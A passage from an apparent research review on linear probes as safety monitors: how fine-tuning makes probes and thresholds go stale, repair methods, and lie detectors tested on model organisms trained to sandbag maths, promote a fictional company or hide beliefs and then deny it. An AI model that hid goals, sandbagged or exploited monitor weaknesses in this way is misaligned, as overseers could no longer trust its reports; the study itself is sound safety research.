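A probe may get worse after fine-tuning because the update erased the distinction between the classes or because the model now represents it differently. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if a probe's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, a typical new probe would reach about 0.948.

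This is good evidence for drift, although a new probe could in principle reach the same accuracy by using a different cue. Other studies also support drift. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the successor model scored higher than the original probe had on the original model. Shire and Kim refitted probes after public model updates and after their own LoRA runs, and AUC changed by a median of only +0.002. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for true statements made fewer errors on post-trained versions of the OLMo-3 models than on the base versions, at every number of labelled examples tested. So ordinary training seems to leave these distinctions readable and sometimes makes them clearer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* points out that the same drift can make a frozen probe unreliable as a training signal.

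### Predicting which probes will fail

An owner with hundreds of probes might want to know which to check first. Duan trained standard machine-learning models, such as random forests, to predict the change in a probe's AUC from information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the monitor, the layer, the purpose of the update, the probe's original accuracy and some measurements of the original activations. Duan compared these models with lookup tables of averages, such as the average drop in AUC for a given monitor and update.

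The predictors ranked cases of a kind missing from their training data. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Missing from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

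If the owner could recheck only 30% of the probes, using the predictor to choose them would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using the alternatives. With only a basic description of the model, monitor, update and layer, the predictor reached a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the other features raised this only to 0.70.

The first two rows of the table probably make the predictor look better than it is. Duan treats LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, but they contain the same adapters and have nearly identical results. When one was missing from the training data, the other was still there. The predictor could identify the matching adapter by its purpose, while the lookup table had to fall back on broader averages. A new kind of fine-tuning would have no such match in the training data. When the model was new, the predictor's advantage was 0.03, below the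 0.05 that Duan had set as the standard for success.

### Repairing a stale probe

Duan's repair method leaves the probe unchanged and maps the new activations back towards their old form. The owner runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation h into something close to the corresponding old one. The frozen probe then scores Ah instead of h. One matrix works for all the monitors at a given layer.

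In a set of 216 cells, 105 did not need repair and the method repaired the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, though. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the probe back above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as repaired at 0.85, and one that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would count at 0.71.

The AUC scores are more convincing than the count of 111. With the best version of the method, privacy probes returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the method depends on matching each prompt's old and new activations. The recovery also strengthens the case for drift, since the old probe could not have learned a new cue.

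However, a repair that restores AUC may not restore a probe's false-positive rate. Duan's paper does not specify how to fit the matrix, so Shire and Kim tried two methods in 27 cases, nine of which were LoRA runs. They had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false-positive rate missed this target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with an unrestricted matrix fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a pure rotation. Their probes had lost little AUC before the repair, so this tested the threshold and not Duan's main claim.

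Shire and Kim got better results by resetting the threshold. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. In nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold can't help a probe that no longer ranks prompts well, but it needs no matrix and no harmful examples.

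A label-free repair may save little labelling for Duan's four monitors. They all classify the prompt, and a harmful prompt stays harmful when the model changes, so the old labels still apply. An owner who has kept the original training prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe without labelling anything. A label-free repair would save more for a monitor of the model's own behaviour, such as lying, because the updated model may behave differently and someone would have to label its new answers.

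Another approach is to build probes that drift less. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and train the probe on these angles. When they combined six layers before measuring the angles, the probes lost at most 0.012 AUC on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3B model. Ordinary probes on a single layer lost 0.05 to 0.10. But anchored probes that used only one layer did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model, losing 0.065 to 0.130. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers, and an ordinary probe that reads all six would be a fairer comparison.

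### Probes that survived much heavier training

Tsatsos started with four base models, which had not yet had any chat training. Each had two successors. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, in which DeepSeek trained the base model on about 800,000 examples selected with the help of DeepSeek's larger R1 model. Neither successor is a LoRA update.

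The probes used XSTest, which has 450 prompts of 18 types. Tsatsos grouped each safe type with the unsafe type that uses the same alarming words, and always tested a probe on a group left out of its training data. This is harder than testing on a random split, which may be one reason these probes started at 0.88 to 0.93 while Duan's XSTest probes started at 0.99.

In the table below, the "turn" θ is the angle between the old and new directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The last column gives the old probe's class separation as a share of a new probe's. Under the previous section's formula for round clouds, this share should equal cos θ.

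| Base model | Successor | AUC before | Change in AUC | Turn | cos θ | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | −0.006 | 33.6° | 83% | 91% |
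| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | +0.017 | 24.2° | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | +0.027 | 17.4° | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | +0.006 | 17.1° | 96% | 99% |

The angle predicted the change in AUC poorly. The largest improvement came with one of the smallest angles, but the 32B chat model had an equally small angle and improved much less. The margins of error on the individual shares range from 8 to 19 percentage points, so the distilled models' advantage over the cos θ prediction is suggestive at best.

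On the 14B chat model, the old probe reached an AUC of 0.926, up from 0.899 on the base model but below the new probe's 0.951. The old probe captured only 88% of the new probe's separation, but still improved because that separation was larger than its own on the base model.

Distillation also turned directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these directions from properties such as whether a prompt was long or began with "How". The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family.

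The probes may still have got worse. With so few prompts, the data for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B are compatible with an AUC loss of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is larger because the tests share most of their training prompts. Results on a second prompt set, which has 1,974 harmful or harmful-sounding prompts, are somewhat reassuring, since AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

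Changing the prompts hurt the probes' performance far more than fine-tuning the model did. Moving the original probes from XSTest to the second set lowered their AUC by 0.09 to 0.24, with no change to the model. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They did much worse on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, as the first section described. A threshold chosen on XSTest missed most of the toxic prompts, so a probe that works as well after an update as before it may still be a poor filter.

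### Why do the results differ?

The main measurements fall into two groups:

| Study | Update | Layers | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA on two chat models | Six fixed layers | Median −0.037 |
| Bakker and Louizos | LoRA and QLoRA on two chat models | Six fixed layers | −0.048 to −0.098 |
| Shire and Kim | LoRA on one base model | Most accurate layer | Median −0.009 |
| Shire and Kim | Public releases and training stages | Most accurate layer | −0.006 to +0.005 |
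| Tsatsos | Distilled and instruction-tuned models | Most accurate layer | −0.011 to +0.027 |

The amount of training doesn't explain this. The probes kept working after DeepSeek's distillation, which involved far more training than a typical small adapter. When Shire and Kim stopped their LoRA runs after 25, 100 and 400 steps, the damage to the threshold was greatest after 25 steps for all three training datasets, although they had predicted it would grow. A short run with a high learning rate might therefore disturb a probe more than a long one, though nobody has tested this on Duan's adapters.

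The monitored property can't account for the gap between studies, although it clearly matters within Duan's study, where all four monitors went through the same updates. Duan and Tsatsos agree that XSTest probes are stable, but Bakker and Louizos's XSTest probes lost 0.05 to 0.10, even though some of them read the same six layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Duan had used. Results for WildGuardMix also conflict. Duan's probes for it often failed, while Shire and Kim's changed by less than 0.01 across eleven public updates. No one else in the table tested a privacy probe, so that result can't be compared with another study's.

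The content of the training data probably matters as well. Duan's harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety training, and lost only 0.017 after the privacy adapter. In Shire and Kim's experiments, safety data disturbed the threshold five to seven times as much as general instructions did. Yet Tsatsos's probes mostly improved on chat models, which developers also train to refuse harmful requests. One possible reason is that the base models had not had this training before. Refusal training may strengthen a weak distinction in a base model, whereas a narrow adapter may disturb a distinction that a chat model already represents well. Shire and Kim found stable AUC after updates to chat models, but those updates were developers' releases and training stages, not small adapters, so this explanation remains untested for LoRA.

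The choice of layer explains some of the gap. Duan included layers where the probe may never have worked especially well, as did Bakker and Louizos, while the others used the best layer. When Shire and Kim tested every second layer, the largest fall in AUC was 0.106. But in eight of ten cases AUC fell by less than 0.05 at every layer they tested, and a simpler probe that Tsatsos tested at every layer never lost more than 0.03. Duan found damage at most depths. Picking a better layer would probably have helped, but seems unlikely to have removed the problem.

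The remaining difference is which tokens the probes used. Duan's probes read only the last token of a prompt, Tsatsos averaged over the last eight, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. The model begins its answer right after the last token of a formatted prompt, and fine-tuning changes how it answers, so activations at that token would plausibly move more than the average over the prompt.

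There is a little evidence that the token position a probe reads affects how much fine-tuning degrades it. One OLMo-2 update lowered AUC by 0.048 when Shire and Kim read the last position, but raised it by 0.003 when they averaged over positions. They also chose a new layer and refitted the probe, so position may not be the only cause. In a check on 12 cells, Duan found a fall of 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Position seems to be the most promising explanation, but it is mostly untested. A clean experiment would keep Duan's adapters and the probes' training prompts, and change only which tokens the probes read.

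### Stable AUC can hide a broken threshold

A fixed threshold can become unreliable even in studies that found stable probes. Shire and Kim tested 18 combinations of public update and dataset, and none was stale by Duan's criteria, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten. In the worst case, the update from base Mistral-7B to its chat version, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUC fell by only 0.006. Detection improved in all ten, so the problem was extra false alarms.

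In one case, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37% between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so checking AUC alone would have missed the drop in detections.

LoRA updates can do the same. On average across five probes, none of Shire and Kim's nine adapters made the probes stale at their chosen layer. But after 25 training steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions.

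Duan's benchmark can't show failures of this kind because it measures AUC and recall at a given false-positive rate, not performance at the old threshold. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate did fall by a median of 0.03 to 0.12, depending on the monitor. These figures are noisy because most tasks have about 150 negative test prompts, and 1% of that is only one or two prompts.

### The same accuracy with a smaller margin

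Accuracy can also stay the same while the classes become easier to confuse. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained three rank-16 adapters on a very early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. One learned from fables and fairy tales, one from repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one from Darwin's writings. New probes then classified sentences as morally loaded or neutral. Their best accuracies were nearly identical, at 0.740 for the story adapter and 0.750 for the other two.

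Reblitz-Richardson next added random noise to the activations and calculated how much it took to push a probe's accuracy below 0.6. The same amount of noise disturbs smaller activations more, so a fair comparison measures noise relative to the typical size of the activations in each layer. On this scale, the noise required was 1.37 for the model trained on moral statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two trained on natural text. The difference between the model trained on moral statements and the one trained on stories was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91).

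The effect is therefore only just distinguishable from zero, and it comes from one training run per dataset on a model that had barely begun its original training. The probes were also new, so the experiment did not test whether older probes go stale. If the result holds up, two fine-tuned models could have the same probe accuracy now but respond differently to the next update. An owner could check for this by repeating the noise test after each update, on the prompts already used to measure the probe's accuracy.

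## Can probes detect behaviour that an adapter has trained in?

Probes can often rank a fine-tuned model's lies above its honest answers, but they miss more than half of the lies when the threshold allows few false alarms. The two main studies seem to disagree about how well probes work. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues found that existing types of probe did little better than chance on models they had fine-tuned to lie. In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested new probes on seven of the same models and reported AUCs above 0.90 for four of them. Both teams trained fresh probes for each fine-tuned model, so neither result can be due to probes that fine-tuning had made out of date.

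### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared lies encouraged by a prompt with lies that come from fine-tuning. For the prompted lies, they gave models trivia questions with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

For the trained lies, the researchers built model organisms with seven hidden behaviours. The maths sandbagger, for example, answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages, and denies underperforming. For each one, they wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. The base model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, along with some ordinary trivia, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers. They then fine-tuned the model on the edited answers without the prompt. They used two base models,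 Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, and dropped one organism that didn't lie consistently, which left 13. The Qwen3.6 versions are rank-128 LoRA adapters.

These models reason in writing before they answer, so the researchers could check that reasoning for signs of the trained belief. A gender organism might reason that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then deny it. The researchers discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the organisms had learned this style of reasoning during training, so they might have been reproducing it without holding the belief. To test this, the researchers gave some organisms new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6. The sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

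The researchers tested four lie detectors:

- The Apollo probe is the 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It learns from factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at the "yes" or "no".
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
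- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning.

The first three used a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. All three did much worse on trained lies (the figures are medians):

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
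| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning may not explain all of these results, because the trained lies also differ from the prompted ones in content. Denying a hidden habit is unlike giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. To separate the two causes, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.5-27B the gender organisms' system prompts, so that it told the same kind of lie without any fine-tuning. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50 and the Unrelated Questions classifier's was 0.51, which shows that these two detectors fail on this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, so fine-tuning is the likely cause of its drop.

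That control covers only the gender behaviour on one base model. The effect on ranking also looks moderate. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.83 (read off a chart) for the Did-You-Lie probe on models trained to show the gender behaviour, roughly 0.07 to 0.10 below its score on the prompted version.

The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the test favoured it, because the researchers had kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. We can't infer from this score how well it would do on a model that lies without writing down why.

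### Probes trained on many more lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues first collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to train their probes. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript. In a typical example, the assistant gives a false answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the assistant says yes. Anyone can label such a transcript without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers wanted to know whether probes trained on these lies would also detect lies that leave no evidence in the text, such as a false denial of a hidden goal.

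They tried four designs, all of which read six layers of the model:

- The linear ensemble fits one linear probe per layer at a single token and averages the results.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with small neural networks.
- The covariance probe combines the six layers at every token of the last exchange and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then classifies the exchange using the averages of these numbers and how they vary together.
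- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

For the organisms, the linear ensemble has about 31,000 trainable weights and the axial probe about 7.6 million.

The scoring method also matters. After the model's denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The contrast score is the probe's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". If the denial was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is the truth, so the contrast should be high, whereas it should be low after an honest denial. The subtraction largely cancels anything that affects both versions equally, such as the conversation's topic or a constant shift caused by the adapter.

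For comparison, the researchers also calculated a "self-report logit", which needs no probe. It is the log-probability of the model admitting the lie ("No") minus that of denying it ("Yes"). Even a model that would always answer "Yes" can give "No" a slightly higher probability when it has lied than when it hasn't.

The researchers tested the probes on the seven Qwen3.6 adapters from the earlier study and an eighth of their own, Bird Labs. Each fine-tuned model answered questions about its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied having, and about the other models' goals, which it truthfully denied having. The researchers removed the written reasoning before scoring. The table shows results for the axial probe, and the last column uses a 2% false-positive rate.

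| Organism | Trained behaviour | Probe AUC | Self-report AUC | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | Recommends a fictional cloud company to some customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Contextual optimism | Overpraises work by apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Hallucinated citations | Invents references on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
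| Self-promotion | Favours itself when comparing AI assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Gender (male) | Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Gender (female) | Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Maths sandbagger | Answers maths wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

AUC predicts the last column poorly. The probe had a higher AUC for the self-promotion organism's lies than for the female gender organism's, but the share of lies it caught was only about a third as large.

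The self-report logit did about as well as the probe overall, with a median AUC of 0.91 for both and a median recall of 39% against 40%. It did much better on the gender organisms. So for these models, an auditor with access to the output probabilities could get about as much from one question as from a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts. A similar method won a track of Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the track that allowed access to activations scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

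Self-report may work less well on other models. Cooney and colleagues asked unmodified models about four of the hidden behaviours. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, and the two Qwen models in at most 2.5%. An auditor can't learn much from a confession if the model confesses to things it was never trained to do.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The figures of 0.52 and 0.65 are balanced accuracies at a fixed threshold, while the October figures are AUCs. On the seven organisms that both studies used, the axial probe detected a median of 37% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. This is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, barely above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The axial probe also had an advantage because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the organism's own honest answers. An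 auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding couldn't tell which answers are honest.

The two studies still differ when both use AUC. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare them directly in an appendix. For this test they left the written reasoning in place, asked no follow-up question and read the denial itself. "AuditBench" here means the four behaviours that Cooney and colleagues adapted from an earlier set of organisms of that name: animal welfare, contextual optimism, hallucinated citations and self-promotion.

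| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe | Single-layer linear probes, new training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Sandbagger | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.86 |

The last column gives the range across the four deepest layers the researchers read. At the best of these layers, a simple linear probe trained on the new data reached a median of 0.86. Replacing it with the axial probe therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap at that layer, and for the whole gap at the worst layer. The rest, at most about 0.11, comes from some mixture of the training data, the test questions and the honest answers used for comparison, which the researchers did not separate.

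Contrast scoring can't explain this gap, since the comparison didn't use it. But it may explain why probe capacity mattered so little in the main test, where the four designs had median AUCs of 0.89 to 0.91 and the linear ensemble nearly matched the axial probe. A good follow-up question may reduce the need for a larger probe. The main test also removed the written reasoning, so this is only a guess.

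Filtering probably matters less, because both teams kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues also discarded honest denials that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged, which may have made lies and honest denials easier to separate.

The role of training data is harder to judge. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained only on questions about which country a famous city is in, asked under various instructions to lie or be honest. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying how they made the training examples. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The best single probe beat the standard one by an average of 0.032 AUC. Picking the best probe for each test set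 raised the gain to 0.108, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results.

This suggests that a probe should learn from many kinds of deception, but more varied training data brought little or no improvement in two experiments. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Hollinsworth and colleagues doubled the number of sources from 14 to 28 while keeping the number of transcripts at 39,000, and average AUC on a test of sabotage by AI agents changed by at most 0.005. Adding more transcripts did help. Neither experiment used the hidden-goal organisms, so it is still unclear how much of the improvement on those organisms came from the new data.

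### Does the model believe what it denies?

All of these scores depend on the labels being right, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically, without representing it as true or false. In either case, if the probe didn't flag the sentence as a lie, the benchmark would wrongly count that as a miss.

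Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of organisms and found that three had been tested only for the intended behaviour. Other work had looked for evidence of belief, including Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues with two kinds of LoRA organism. Its Soft-Trigger models give wrong answers when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain group. The test phrases were absent from the training data, but a model could still have learned to answer wrongly by reflex to any phrase in the group. The Gender-Secret models are trained to know the user's gender and deny it. They are better evidence of belief, but one that Cooney and colleagues tested on new tasks assumed the trained gender only 49% of the time.

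To show that a model holds a hidden belief, researchers have to detect that belief by some method, which is already a form of lie detection. A benchmark that includes only lies verified this way leaves out any that no method can detect. It may therefore be easier than the cases that matter most, where a model gives no sign of its belief anywhere.

The maths sandbagger shows how hard it is to interpret a miss. Its written reasoning contains statements such as "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English", but the axial probe caught only 5% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the wording may be partly responsible, because the other organisms tend to reason that they do or know something, not that someone trained them to do it. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It ranked the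 sandbagger's lies somewhat better than the probe did, with an AUC of 0.80. Like the probe, though, it did worst on this organism, and it caught only 6% of the lies.

The researchers then gave the sandbagger a maths question and left its wrong answer in the conversation, without the reasoning, before asking about the hidden goal. The probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which they take as evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal when asked without such an example, and that the probe detects the lie once an example brings the belief to mind.

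The probe may have reacted to the wrong answer rather than to a revived belief. When the model gives a wrong answer and then denies underperforming, the transcript contains evidence of the lie, and the probe's training data consisted mostly of lies of that kind. The honest denials followed questions on other organisms' topics, where the sandbagger had no reason to misbehave. Adding an example of the behaviour raised AUC for all eight organisms, which fits both explanations.

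The Bird Labs organism gives clearer evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one adapter to make the model behave differently depending on whether a line in the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise or free customer. With enterprise users, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to questions about GPUs. With free users, a KL penalty kept it close to the original model, and it never recommended the company. The model told both groups that it had no goal of promoting Bird Labs, which was a lie only when it said so to enterprise users.

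The probe's AUC was 0.997 for enterprise users and 0.745 for free users. At the threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies, it flagged 2% of the same kind of denial to free users. Since the adapter and the questions were the same, the probe was responding to something that the enterprise tier activated. Even so, the free-tier AUC is well above the 0.5 or so that a model with no hidden goal should score. Topic may account for some of the separation, because the false denials are all about Bird Labs and the honest ones are about other goals. A trace of the goal may also remain in the free tier. An auditor who tested only as a free user would have found almost nothing, however good the probe was.

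### Is the probe reading the model or the transcript?

If a fine-tuned model's lies are worded differently from its honest answers, a probe can tell them apart without detecting any belief. Al Zami and colleagues check for this by running the fine-tuned model's transcripts through the base model, which never learned the hidden behaviour, and applying the probe again. If the probe still separates the lies from the honest answers, it is responding to the text.

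They applied the check to the Liars' Bench adapters with a detector they call a knowledge direction. To build it, they gave a model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed every question with the same denial of knowing the answer. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, so it should show whether a model knows what it denies knowing.

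| Adapter | AUC in the fine-tuned model | AUC in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gender-Secret | 0.861 | 0.629 |
| Mistral, Gender-Secret | 0.440 | 0.497 |
| Llama, Soft-Trigger (greeting) | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| Llama, Soft-Trigger (time) | 0.940 | 0.937 |

The Soft-Trigger scores are the highest in the table, but they provide almost no information about the adapter, because the trigger phrase is in the prompt and the base model's activations reflect it just as well. On Llama's Gender-Secret model, however, the detector seems to respond to something that fine-tuning added.

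Even that result is fragile. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the Gender-Secret transcripts with 1,000 random directions, and 2.5% of these had an AUC above 0.824. Random directions can score this high because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, so many arbitrary probes pick up the same large differences. The knowledge direction's AUC was less than 0.04 above that threshold. A version of the direction built without the benchmark's question template scored only 0.747, and the Mistral result was no better than chance. The lies and honest answers were also about different topics.

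The same check would help with the hidden-goal organisms, whose lies and honest denials also differ in topic. It would be especially useful for the sandbagger follow-up. If the base model's activations separated those transcripts just as well, the rise to 0.93 would be little evidence of what the sandbagger believes.

### A lie, or just a different adapter?

Some experiments train one model to be honest and another to be dishonest, then train a probe to tell their activations apart. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, did this with five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, Zolfaghari trained one LoRA adapter on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set that tests common misconceptions, and another on plausible but wrong answers. Zolfaghari does not claim that the model trained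 on wrong answers knows the right ones, and calls its behaviour "synthetic dishonesty".

Linear probes separated the honest and dishonest variants with an AUC of 1.000 within the first three layers of four models, and 0.9997 in the fifth model. Probes on the original models, without adapters, reached 0.72 to 0.84, so the text alone explains part of the separation. The rest may not reflect dishonesty, because a probe also separated two adapters that Zolfaghari trained on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 starting from the first layer. Any two adapters seem to produce distinguishable activations, so near-perfect separation between an honest and a dishonest one is not evidence that the probe has found a representation of lying.

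Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, because the directions that represent them have an average absolute cosine below 0.05. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fingerprint came from a different pair of adapters and each pair probably has its own. Even if the honest and dishonest adapters differed only by their own fingerprint, that fingerprint would still be nearly perpendicular to an unrelated pair's.

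The paraphrase test is also hard to interpret. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the original probe's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and the paper concludes that the probe depends on surface wording. But in four of the five models, the probe had scored at least 0.99 on MMLU, a set of exam questions that shares no wording with TruthfulQA. The original computing environment was lost, so the adapters in the paraphrase test may have used different training settings. If so, the probe may have failed because it relied on features specific to the original adapters.

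This objection applies less to the hidden-goal results. Each probe there learned to separate honest from dishonest transcripts that ran through the same adapter, so both classes carried the same fingerprint and it could not help the probe tell them apart. The organism's lies and honest denials also came from one adapter, as did the Bird Labs denials to enterprise and free users.

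## What happens when a model is trained against its own probes?

The fine-tuning described so far did not target probes, so any damage to them was a side effect. A developer can also train a model on a probe's score. This changes the model's behaviour far more if the developer keeps refitting the probe during training than if the probe stays fixed. Afterwards, the original probe can stop working, but a newly trained one can still detect the same property.

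### Earlier experiments

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a sycophancy probe inside a reward model, a separate model that scores a chatbot's answers, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They had a chatbot write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. With the ordinary reward, choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, but with the penalty it made the feedback depend less on this. The chatbot's weights never changed, so the experiment couldn't show what training a model against a probe does to a monitor.

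In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used probes to train LoRA adapters for the small model Gemma-3-1B in two ways. First, a probe picked the least and most toxic of five answers to each prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. This cut toxic answers from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier picked the answers. New probes reached an AUC of 0.926 on the probe-trained model but only 0.770 on the classifier-trained one. Second, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty. The model then gave toxic answers to 35 of 100 prompts, compared with 38 without the penalty, which is too small a difference to mean much. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy, so it's hard to know why new probes did worse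 on the classifier-trained model than on the probe-trained one.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to teach Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't change the activations used to compute the reward. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. The rest came from detecting errors as the model wrote and having it correct or retract them. After training, the reward probes chose good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, although Prasad and colleagues warn that this might change with more training.

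### Training against a refitted probe

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probes provide the only alignment signal. The harmfulness experiments start with two models that comply with harmful requests. One is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation. The other is Llama 3 8B Instruct after "abliteration", a procedure that removes the directions in activation space that produce refusals. Training works as follows:

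1. The researchers fit a probe to layer-19 activations from 750 harmful and 750 benign answers in BeaverTails, a labelled dataset. Each token gets the label of its whole answer, and a score z above zero means "harmful".
2. The current model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts. These answers are "on-policy", meaning that the model in training writes them itself.
3. The probe scores every token of these answers. A token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the probe loss, which is averaged over all tokens.
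4. A KL penalty compares the model's predictions with the original model's on 16 ordinary instruction-following examples.
5. The combined loss updates a rank-64 LoRA adapter, while the probe stays fixed.
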